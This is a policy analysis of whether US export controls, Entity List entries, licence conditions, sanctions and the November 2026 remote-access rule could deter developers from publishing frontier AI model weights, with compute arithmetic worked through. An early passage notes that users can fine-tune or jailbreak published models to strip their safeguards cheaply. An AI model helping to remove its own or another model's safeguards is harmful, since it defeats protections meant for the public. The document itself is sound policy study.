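# Cutting off chips and cloud computing as a penalty for releasing frontier AI weights

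## What the penalty is and what it would have to do

Once trained, an AI model of the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants is a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. The weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Other developers, the strongest of them now Chinese, put the weights online for anyone to download, run and change. Such a model has open weights, and the organization that publishes it is the releaser.

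A government that thinks a model is too dangerous to publish has little direct power over a company in another country that plans to release it. One option is to threaten the company's future supply of compute, the computing capacity used to train and run models. If the company published the weights, it could no longer buy advanced chips or rent them in other companies' data centres. The United States is the obvious country to make this threat, because American companies design the leading AI chips and US export rules still apply to those chips abroad. Since January 2025 it has restricted or threatened to restrict several Chinese developers, but always for stated reasons other than the publication of weights. Their experience is therefore useful but imperfect evidence on whether the threat would stop a release.

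### Why the penalty can touch only future models

Nobody can recall published weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary*, a study for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, that users can get past the developer's safeguards. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples, or jailbreak it with prompts worded to get around its refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, put the cost of stripping the safeguards from one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of compute. Users also adapt such models, rename them and build them into other products, and the committee considers the copies far harder to trace than equipment.

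A government can cut off access to a model that stays on its developer's servers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The government later relented. Sending the same letter to a developer the day after it released a model's weights would not cut off access, because other people would already have copies.

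Cutting off chips and cloud computing penalizes the company but doesn't affect the copies of the model it has already published. It can delay or weaken the company's next model and make it harder for the company to offer the current one as a paid service. The threat of the penalty has to deter the company before it publishes the weights. Carrying out the penalty afterwards doesn't undo the release, and any benefit would come from influencing whether that company or another releases the weights of its next model.

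People disagree about whether stopping releases is worth this trouble. The House Homeland Security Committee's case for stopping them rests largely on the risk of cyberattacks. It cites an American developer's finding, in September 2026, that one Chinese company's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits at about the level of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back from general release five months earlier as too dangerous. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and several dozen other companies argued in a public letter that closed models are not inherently safer, because outsiders can breach or misuse them too, and that concentrating advanced capability in a few closed systems creates single points of failure, according to an August 2026 summary by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). A government can sensibly use the penalty only if it has already settled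 whether stopping the release of the model in question is worthwhile.

### What a releaser needs compute for

The developer first trains the model by feeding it text, broken into word fragments called tokens, and adjusting the weights slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. By a common rule of thumb, this takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Training a model with hundreds of billions of weights on trillions of tokens therefore occupies thousands of linked chips for weeks or months, and the experiments that precede a training run need still more chips.

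Running the model for users, or serving it, takes about two operations per weight for each token the model reads or writes. Many recent models need less computation because they use only a fraction of their weights at a time. Beam, an open-weight model that the American startup Reflection AI released in October 2026, has 501 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them on a query, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Each token therefore takes about 46 billion operations. That is tiny compared with a training run, but the computation is repeated for every token and every user, so a popular service can need as much hardware as the training did.

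A shortage of chips for training would make a developer fall behind with its next model. If it also lacked the chips to serve its current model, it would lose customers who pay for access, but the model would keep spreading because other companies can download the weights and run them in their own cloud. The developer may also earn money from those copies, since the House Homeland Security Committee found that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A chip ban would not directly reduce that income.

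Chinese developers depend on foreign compute, and the threat to cut them off would be empty if they didn't. They get compute by buying chips and by remote access, which means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network. The House Select Committee on the CCP traced their dependence on foreign cloud computing to China's weakness in chipmaking equipment. By November 2026, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* was describing an aggressive clampdown by the US government and American AI companies on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on.

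Comparing what a releaser has with what it stands to lose requires a unit of computing power. US export rules score chips by total processing performance, or TPP, and the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the entry for advanced chips around that score. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, for years the standard chip for training large models, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the score is the same.

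Few developers own only one type of chip, and analysts convert a mixed collection into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total TPP. Take an invented company with 2,000 H100s and 10,000 H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, with a TPP of about 2,370:

(2,000 × 15,800 + 10,000 × 2,370) ÷ 15,800 = 3,500 H100-equivalents

The company's 12,000 chips have the arithmetic power of about 3,500 H100s. The conversion is rough because TPP leaves out memory. An H20 reads from its memory somewhat faster than an H100, and serving a model to users depends heavily on that speed. The 10,000 H20s are therefore more useful to a company with many users than their rating of 1,500 H100-equivalents suggests.

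### Three purposes for the same measure

Most of the evidence concerns four Chinese developers. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, makes the GLM models in Beijing, and its investors have included Alibaba and Tencent, as the Malay Mail (2025) reported. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and CEPA judged its Kimi K3 to be not far behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at half the cost. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, publishes the Qwen models and runs one of China's largest cloud businesses, so it both uses compute and rents it out. In April 2026, two committee chairmen singled out DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and a smaller company called MiniMax when they opened the inquiry behind the November report, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen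 Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026).

A government that refuses chips to an AI company may be pursuing denial, which means slowing a rival's progress whatever the rival does. It may instead be penalizing release, in which case it cuts off chips only if the company publishes its weights. Or it may be punishing some other conduct. The company loses the same chips in each case, but its best response differs. Only a penalty for release gives it a reason to keep its weights private. Under denial, it gains nothing by doing so and may as well publish. If the government is punishing other conduct, the company has a reason to stop that conduct or hide it better, but it can go on publishing.

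The clearest recent case of denial is a rule on rented computing published in November 2026 by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the aim is to keep companies based in China and certain other countries from "training or running" advanced models on large amounts of US-derived compute abroad. BIS justifies this by the danger that such models will support military and intelligence work, including weapons development and cyber-espionage. The rule covers a developer because of where it is headquartered, even if it keeps its models closed.

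Denial also weakens the conditional penalty, because a government cannot threaten to take away what it already refuses to supply. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy somewhat by moving chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review for China. A conditional penalty could remove legal access of that sort, but each further step towards full denial leaves less of it to remove.

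The measures aimed at particular companies punish, or guard against, conduct other than releasing weights. In January 2025, BIS put Z.ai on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that need a licence to receive goods, software or technology under US export rules. BIS said in the Federal Register (2025) that the company had advanced China's military modernization through AI research. An interagency panel also approved listing DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. The reported ground for listing DeepSeek was support for China's military and intelligence operations, according to Morales (2026) in *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List*.

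The complaint against Moonshot was about how it had built its model. In July 2026 a White House official accused it of using banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3 and of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House*. Some officials then suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, which brought the debate close to a penalty for release. But Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes the suggested restrictions as retaliation for the alleged distillation. Zhou found that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List for distillation either.

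For the most recent listings, which took effect on 25 November 2026, BIS cited another ground, a "significant risk" that controlled chips would be diverted to users or places the law does not allow. The listings cover seven companies in Southeast Asia, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies as an Alibaba subsidiary. BIS did not assert that any diversion had taken place, and Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). A month before these listings, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies with ties to a former Google engineer over stolen trade secrets, as ChinaTechNews' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026) reported.

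So as of early December 2026, none of these US measures gives the publication of weights as its reason. Even the House Homeland Security Committee, which clearly sees open weights as part of the danger, aims its recommendation on imposing costs at "illicit extraction" from American models. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which placed new controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models but left out open ones. The bureau never enforced the rule and has now formally withdrawn it.

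Officials may have minded the releases more than they admitted in their notices, but a developer could not learn from those notices what it would keep by not publishing. Z.ai has continued to release models while on the Entity List. The weights of its GLM-5.3 went public in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), some 21 months after the listing. This shows that a listed company can still produce models worth publishing, but it is weak evidence about deterrence, because nobody had offered to lift the listing if Z.ai stopped.

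### Four questions about any such threat

A little algebra helps to show what the threat would have to do. Let *C* be the compute that the measure would take from the releaser, in H100-equivalents, and *r* the share of it that the releaser could replace from elsewhere. Let *v* be what one H100-equivalent is worth to the company, and *G* what it gains by publishing the weights instead of keeping them closed. Finally, let *p* be the chance, in the releaser's own estimate, that the cut-off comes if it publishes, and *q* the chance that it comes anyway. The threat deters if

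(*p* − *q*) × *v* × *C* × (1 − *r*) > *G*

Suppose a measure would remove 10,000 H100-equivalents and the releaser could replace 40 per cent of them. That leaves a loss of 6,000. If the releaser puts the chance of a cut-off at 70 per cent when it publishes and 50 per cent when it does not, publishing adds only 20 percentage points to the risk, and the threat weighs no more than the certain loss of 1,200. These numbers are invented, and real values of *v* and *G* are hard to come by, especially for companies that run at a loss with state support. But a threat can fail through any one of the terms, however strong the others are, and each gives a question to put to a proposed penalty:

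1. Does the measure reach the compute that the releaser will need in future, both the chips it buys and the ones it rents?
2. How much of the loss can the releaser replace from stockpiles, smuggling and domestic chips?
3. Is the loss that remains larger than the gain from release?
4. Does the releaser believe that the penalty depends on whether it publishes?

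## Choosing the legal instrument: what an Entity List entry stops and what it leaves open

How much compute a government can threaten to take away, the *C* in the inequality, depends on the legal instrument it uses. The Entity List is the obvious candidate, because the US government can use it against a single foreign organization without passing a law or writing a new rule. But US rules already require a licence to sell the most advanced chips to a Chinese company, so listing that company changes less than one might expect.

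### How a company gets onto the list

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and from the Treasury where appropriate. Any of these agencies can propose a company to the chair, who comes from Commerce. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee votes within 30 days of the chair circulating the proposal, unless the members unanimously agree to wait. A majority can add a company. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to two higher interagency boards and finally to the President. BIS then publishes the entry without inviting public comment, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind these rules, exempts it from doing so.

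Getting off the list is harder. A listed company can request removal in writing, but the committee must agree unanimously, and the company cannot appeal the decision to anyone else in the department. A single agency can therefore block a removal unless another agency escalates the matter. This makes a listing awkward to use as a conditional penalty, because Commerce cannot guarantee on its own that a developer will be removed once it stops publishing weights.

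An Entity List entry may also come too late, because a developer can announce a model and upload its weights on the same day, while the committee has up to a month to vote. To act immediately, the committee would have to approve the listing in advance and hold it back, much as the government has reportedly done with DeepSeek for other reasons. BIS can move faster by notifying particular exporters that they need a licence to supply a named company. It can do this orally if necessary, then send written notice within two working days. Only a few companies sell advanced AI chips, so a few notices could cover much of the supply.

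BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* sets the legal test for listing a company. The government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the company has taken part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or that there is a significant risk it will. This wording comes from a rule that BIS (2008) adopted to widen the grounds for listing. The section also forbids BIS to list any US person, so BIS cannot use a listing to penalize an American company that releases weights, such as Reflection AI.

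### What the listing reaches

Each entry sets out which goods need a licence and how officials will treat applications. For Chinese technology companies, the entry usually covers everything subject to US export rules and sets a presumption of denial, which means officials will refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. Exporters also lose almost all the standing exceptions that let them ship some goods without applying. The licence requirement applies whether the listed company is the buyer, an intermediary, the final recipient or the end user, so buying through a middleman doesn't make the sale legal.

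The rules cover goods that leave the United States. But Nvidia designs its chips in California and has them made mostly in Taiwan, and many go from there to server makers elsewhere in Asia without entering the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, US jurisdiction also covers a foreign-made item if its maker produced it directly with certain US technology or software, or in a plant that depends on certain US equipment. The manufacturer in Taiwan and anyone who resells the chip then need a US licence to ship it to a listed company.

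The rule has several versions, each for a different class of goods. The version for advanced chips has applied to all destinations since January 2025. BIS kept that scope when it withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

It does not cover every chip, however. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the thresholds for the top class of controlled chips: a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and the density threshold stops manufacturers from avoiding the first limit by selling many small, efficient chips. A lower class covers some slower chips, but none with a TPP under 1,600. A chip with a TPP of 1,500 that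 a Taiwanese company makes and ships straight to China may therefore be outside US jurisdiction, and an ordinary listing would not stop the sale.

The committee can narrow this gap by adding a footnote to the entry, which extends the restrictions to more foreign goods made with US technology. Footnote 4, which BIS created for companies involved in supercomputing, is the natural choice for an AI developer, and a government that wanted the listing to restrict the developer as much as possible would use it.

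For the most advanced chips, a listing mostly changes how officials treat a licence application that a Chinese company's supplier already has to make. Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to sell these chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is. On 31 May 2026 it confirmed that this includes their subsidiaries in other countries (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). An unlisted company in China might get approval for H200-class chips, which BIS has reviewed case by case since January 2026. But a listed company would fail one of the conditions in the Federal Register, which is that no end-user control prohibits the sale.

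Suppose a Chinese developer owns 30,000 H100-equivalents and hopes to buy 20,000 more under licence next year. It expects officials to approve half of those and smugglers to supply another 5,000, which would bring its total to 45,000. An Entity List entry would stop the licensed purchases, so *C* is about 10,000. The listing would not affect the 30,000 it already owns, and the smuggled 5,000 were already illegal. The listing would also cut off ordinary processors, networking equipment and other goods that an unlisted company can often buy freely. These matter for building a data centre, but they are easier to replace.

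A developer in France would lose far more. It can generally buy the same chips without a licence, but once listed it would have to apply for one and face a presumption of denial. The Entity List is therefore strongest against developers in friendly countries, but the United States is least likely to threaten them.

### What a listed company can still do

A listing restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. A company that keeps running chips it already has does none of these, and the listing gives BIS no power to take the chips back. Spare parts and replacement servers become harder to get, so the company's stock of working chips will shrink as equipment fails, but that takes years.

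A listing also does little about goods made and sold inside China. Even when the United States claims jurisdiction over a Chinese chip because its maker used American tools, it has few practical ways to stop one Chinese company from selling that chip to another.

Rented compute has been the largest gap. On the traditional reading of the rules, a cloud company that keeps the chips in its own data centre and lets a customer use them over a network is selling a service and exports nothing to that customer. A listed developer could therefore rent the same chips it could not legally buy.

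That reading is less safe than it was. The January 2026 policy requires recipients of licensed chips in China to screen their customers and keep out remote users prohibited by the export rules, so a Chinese cloud company that obtained H200s on these terms could not rent them to a developer on the Entity List. The November 2026 rule on rented computing goes further and covers Chinese customers whether or not BIS has listed them. In that rule, BIS also asserted that some earlier rental arrangements had always needed a licence, a claim Morrison Foerster calls "contestable". For chips sold without these conditions, a listing by itself still does little to restrict rentals.

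An Entity List entry restricts what people may supply to the company, but it doesn't stop Americans from paying for its services or downloading its models.

### Subsidiaries and the suspended 50 per cent rule

An Entity List entry traditionally applied only to the legal entities it named, so a separately incorporated subsidiary could go on buying American goods as long as it didn't pass them to its listed parent. On 30 September 2025 BIS published a rule to end this by extending the restrictions to any company that listed companies own by 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly, alone or together. If one listed company owned 30 per cent of a business and another owned 25 per cent, the rule would cover the business, because their combined share is 55 per cent. The rule doesn't extend to a listed company's parent, so BIS's listing of Apex, reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, would not bring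 in Alibaba.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. It would have added controls on an estimated 20,000 companies in China (Koren and Spicher, 2026, *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*). China retaliated, and after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, Commerce agreed to suspend the rule. The suspension runs from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

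BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension of the 50 per cent rule until 10 January 2027. On the day BIS published the extension, China said it would keep its own export controls on 16 American organizations suspended for another two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) linked that decision to the latest round of trade talks. As of early December 2026, the 50 per cent rule is still in the regulations but has no effect. It will take effect again in January unless BIS extends the suspension again.

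The suspension matters less for advanced chips than one would expect from the figure of 20,000, because the licence requirement for Chinese companies already covers their subsidiaries abroad. BIS can also send exporters a letter about a subsidiary it believes is acting as a front. The suspension matters more for ordinary equipment and for chips that officials review case by case. An unlisted subsidiary could apply for H200s without its parent's presumption of denial, although officials could still refuse because of the connection.

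The suspension also makes it hard for a company releasing weights to judge how severe the penalty would be. The same Entity List entry could cover only that company one month and its whole group the next, depending on trade talks unrelated to its models.

### Other ways to cut off a releaser

Instead of adding a developer to the Entity List, the government could refuse individual licences. This requires no public entry, and officials can start approving licences again as soon as the developer changes course, whereas removing it from the list would take a unanimous vote. But a refusal affects only goods that need a licence. BIS can extend the requirement by letter, as it did in April 2025 when it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The developer may also attribute a quiet refusal to general hostility unless somebody tells it that publishing the weights was the reason.

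Unlike a listing, a licence can also carry conditions. BIS could approve a sale of H200s on condition that the buyer does not publish the weights of any model trained on them above a certain level of capability. This would tie the supply of chips directly to the conduct the government wants to influence, and the developer would know what it had to do to keep receiving them. BIS would struggle to check which chips trained which model, and the condition would not affect a developer that could manage without licensed chips. Still, a licence with conditions seems to be the export-control option best suited to a conditional penalty.

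Treasury blocking sanctions are much harsher. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which runs US sanctions, can freeze a company's property under US jurisdiction and forbid Americans to deal with it. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) traces this power to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a different statute from the one behind the Entity List. American cloud companies would have to stop serving the developer anywhere in the world, and many foreign ones would probably stop too, because they need American banks and suppliers. The Treasury also has its own 50 per cent ownership rule, which has not been suspended.

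Blocking sanctions reach rented compute, subsidiaries and income from American customers, all of which an Entity List entry can miss. They would also do far more collateral damage. Blocking a small laboratory might be manageable, but blocking Alibaba would disrupt a great deal of ordinary trade and hurt its American shareholders, so a threat to do so over one model may not be believable. The emergency powers statute also bars the President from using it to restrict the import or export of "informational materials", and a company sanctioned for publishing weights could argue that they qualify.

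People sometimes confuse these measures with the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which Congress created in section 1260H of the defence authorization act for 2021. That list limits whom the Defense Department may buy from and can damage a company's reputation with investors, but it doesn't control exports, so a company on that list alone can buy the same chips as before.

| Instrument | New chips | Rented compute | Main weakness as a penalty for release |
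|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List entry | Stops sales of goods under US rules | Largely untouched on the traditional reading | Removal needs a unanimous vote |
| Licence refusal or letter to exporters | Stops sales of the goods concerned | Only through conditions on the chips' owner | The company may not know the reason |
| Treasury blocking sanctions | Stops sales by Americans and deters many others | Stops American providers and deters many others | Heavy damage to other trade |
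| Pentagon list | No effect | No effect | Takes away no compute |

### Could publishing weights be a lawful ground?

The listing standard is worded broadly enough that BIS could probably add an entity for publishing AI weights, but nobody has tested this yet. BIS's section on listings gives five examples of conduct that can justify an entry, including support for terrorism, the supply of conventional weapons and obstruction of US inspections. Publishing AI weights is not among them, but BIS calls the examples "illustrative".

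One example comes fairly close, covering actions that could enhance the military capability of governments the State Department has designated as sponsors of terrorism. A developer that puts weights online makes them available to everyone, including Iran and North Korea. If tests showed that the model could build working cyberattacks, the government could argue that publication might strengthen those countries' forces. It would need facts about the particular model, since a general dislike of open weights would hardly count as "specific and articulable". The standard also includes a significant risk of future conduct, so the committee could act on an announced release before it happened.

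The most serious objection a developer could raise is that it would be odd for BIS to punish a company for something BIS's own regulations don't cover. Export rules generally don't apply to technology or software that somebody has made available to the public without restrictions, so anyone may send it abroad without a licence.

The listing standard does not require a violation, which weakens this objection. BIS listed Z.ai over its AI research, even though a Chinese company breaks no US export rule simply by doing research at home. The exemption for published material determines only whether a person needs a licence to send the weights somewhere. It does not oblige the United States to keep supplying chips to the company that published them.

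In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule created the one US control on model weights. It added an entry, ECCN 4E091, to the Commerce Department's catalogue of controlled goods, covering the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so reaching that threshold in 100 days would take roughly 29,000 of them. The rule also had its own foreign direct product provision, under which weights that a foreign company trained outside the United States on controlled chips could fall under US jurisdiction, on the theory that they were a product of American technology.

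BIS's reasons for leaving out published weights depended heavily on circumstances at the time. It knew of no open-weight model trained with that much computation, it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, and it thought that "for now" the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. It said the government would keep watching and consider action if the risks grew. Nothing in this reasoning suggests that BIS thought it lacked the power to act against open weights. Models such as Kimi K3 have since weakened its claim that open models are less powerful than closed ones.

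The exemption also had a perverse effect. A foreign developer that trained a very large model on American chips would have needed a licence to send the closed weights to a partner abroad, but could have avoided the requirement by publishing them. Because the rule also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, a single strong open release would have exempted every weaker closed model.

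BIS removed ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, in November 2026 along with most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule. No entry on the Commerce Control List now covers model weights as such, so a foreign developer that publishes them breaks no US licensing rule. BIS would have to write a new control and also deal with the general exemption for published technology to make the publication itself a violation. It could add the developer to the Entity List without doing either, because the standard for listing did not change.

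Listing a company for publishing weights would therefore probably be lawful. Cremean argues that courts tend to uphold the government's decisions on exports, so a court challenge would be unlikely to succeed in any case. Consistency is the harder problem, because American companies publish weights too, and BIS cannot list them. BIS would have to explain why a Chinese model threatens national security when an American one of similar ability does not, or set the threshold for listing above the capability of any model whose weights an American company has published so far.

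BIS could deal with part of this by amending its list of examples to include publishing the weights of a model that has shown dangerous abilities in specified tests. The 2018 statute would let it do so without a comment period. Developers would then know before publishing what would put them on the Entity List.

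## Cutting off rented computing: the November 2026 rule on remote access

Even if BIS had made publishing weights a ground for listing, a listed developer could still have rented the chips it was not allowed to buy. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network falls outside the export rules. It repeated that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a November 2026 note by the law firm Wiley Rein. On 19 November 2026, BIS sharply narrowed this position with a rule that requires a licence for chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

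### Why renting abroad undercut the chip controls

A developer gives up very little by training a model in another country. It sends its data and code over the network, and when the run ends it downloads the weights. The 501 billion weights in Reflection AI's Beam, stored at 16 bits each, take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. The developer can then publish the weights or sell access to the model, just as if the training had happened at home.

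Chinese companies made heavy use of rented computing abroad. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, wrote in early 2025 that companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had "unfettered access" to chips abroad through cloud companies. It also counted about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction in Malaysia. That would power about two million H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server, though Chinese customers would not have used them all. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarized a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that by November 2026 data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies. Parekh adds that the US government had largely chosen this arrangement, and that most of what the newspaper described was legal.

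Japan was another source of rented computing. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* describes a deal between the Chinese internet company Tencent and a Japanese provider, Datasection, for 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips near Osaka. The contract was worth more than $1.2 billion over three years, or about $3 per chip per hour if the chips ran continuously. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the contract covered the equivalent of about 34,000 H100s. That is more than the 29,000 H100s needed to reach the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

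A government can also cut off rented chips faster than any other compute, because a developer loses them the day the provider closes its account. Cutting off rentals could therefore hurt a releaser within weeks. A ban on new purchases might take a year or more to affect its work, because it can keep using the chips it owns until they wear out.

### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies check the identity of their foreign customers and report any who were training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Officials would mainly have learned who was renting. The department had not finalized the proposal when the administration changed a year later.

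The AI Diffusion Rule addressed the problem indirectly by limiting how many advanced chips most countries could import. According to Quartz (2026), the new administration opened another gap in May 2025 when it announced that it would not enforce the rule. Chinese AI companies may have bought high-end Nvidia chips outright through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia, without the licences that BIS later said they had needed all along.

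The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over remote access. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, the same month the administration reopened a route for H200 sales to China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a research group, concluded that the two developments sent mixed signals. Gear Live reported that the Senate version was still awaiting a vote in the summer. In mid-November Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, thought the Act or something like it would probably move forward. On 4 December Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, still listed it among legislation on the way, so it had not yet become law.

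BIS released its own rule on 16 November without waiting for the Act. The rule took effect three days later, without the usual public comment period first. BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip that step (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then change the rule.

### What the rule requires

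The rule adopted by the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The rule is narrower than some summaries suggest, including AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which describe it as treating remote access to chips as an export. More than 20 countries are under a US arms embargo, including Iran and North Korea, but the one that matters for AI is China, which includes Hong Kong under US export rules.

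So the rule still controls the movement of chips, but it also takes into account how the data centre will use them. If Nvidia's distributor sells servers to a Thai operator and knows that the operator will rent them to Moonshot, the distributor needs a licence for the sale. The restriction depends on where the data centre's customer is headquartered, so it also covers data centres in Osaka or Frankfurt. Johnson's description of it as applying to data centres in the embargoed countries is therefore too narrow.

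If an operator buys chips for local customers and signs up a Chinese developer a year later, BIS requires it to obtain a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export. The export rules count a change in an item's use as a transfer within a country, so BIS can regulate a rental agreement without declaring that logging in is an export. Morrison Foerster notes that an American chip remains covered after a foreign manufacturer has built it into its own server. Many other foreign products with only a small share of American content fall outside the rules.

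In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is very likely, and a supplier cannot avoid knowledge by choosing not to ask. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any indirect Chinese ownership.

Officials will review licence applications case by case. On paper, this is less strict than the presumption of denial that usually applies to organisations on the Entity List. A data centre operator could in principle get permission to serve one Chinese developer but not another.

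BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks which products or videos to show a user, because it does not see the same threat to national security in them. The exemption is valuable to ByteDance and Alibaba, which both run recommendation on a huge scale. It also creates a problem for the data centre operator, because chips used to rank videos can also train a language model. The operator would need to know what its customer is running, but cloud companies usually promise not to inspect their customers' work.

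### How much computing the threshold leaves

The rule defines a significant volume as more than 12,000,000 units of TPP, added up across all the chips involved. In H100s this is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

or about 330 of the newer B200s. Morrison Foerster's description, which refers to "companies" in the plural, suggests that BIS adds together everything a data centre supplies to customers from the listed countries. Two Chinese developers renting 400 H100s each from the same operator would then exceed the limit between them.

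A developer can still do a lot with 760 H100s. DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, which it released in December 2024, took 2.79 million chip-hours. It used H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with slower links between chips but the same TPP. On 760 of them the same run would take

2,790,000 ÷ 760 ≈ 3,670 hours

which is 153 days, or about five months. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the experiments that came before the final run, so the whole project would have taken longer. Still, a Chinese developer could train a model of V3's class, among the best open-weight models in the world two years ago, in a single foreign data centre without anyone needing a licence.

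Training a frontier model with 10²⁶ operations would take 760 H100s more than ten years. The threshold therefore blocks large training runs but allows smaller models and fine-tuning. If training methods keep improving, 760 chips will produce a better model each year, and BIS would have to lower the threshold to keep the same limit on capability.

A developer could try to get around the limit by renting 700 H100s at each of ten sites. But the rule adds together "linked data centres", meaning facilities that are networked to share resources and balance workloads as a single whole. The chips in a large training run must constantly exchange results, so ten sites training one model would almost certainly count as linked, and their 7,000 H100s are about nine times the limit.

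Serving a model to users is much easier to split across sites. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model of Beam's size if each weight takes up 8 bits. A site with 760 H100s could run 95 copies that don't need to communicate with each other. Ten data centres, owned by different companies and sharing no workload, might each stay under the limit while together serving many users. BIS could argue that the developer links the sites by directing users to whichever is free. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method for counting computing power towards it as key subjects for public comment, so both may change.

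For a penalty on release, this means that the rule threatens a developer's next large model far more than its current business.

### Services that were already running

A data centre that was already supplying a significant volume of computing to Chinese companies before the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Chips already in transit when the rule took effect can still arrive under the old terms until 21 December, on certain conditions.

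The consequence for missing the deadline is oddly mild. Under BIS's text, such a data centre must get a licence or "face future export restrictions". An operator that plans to keep buying Nvidia chips can't risk that. But one that has already filled its building and has a three-year contract with a Chinese customer might keep collecting rent until its chips are obsolete. It would be taking a legal risk as well as a commercial one, because BIS claims that some earlier arrangements of this kind always needed a licence. That claim is disputed, but few operators will want to be the test case.

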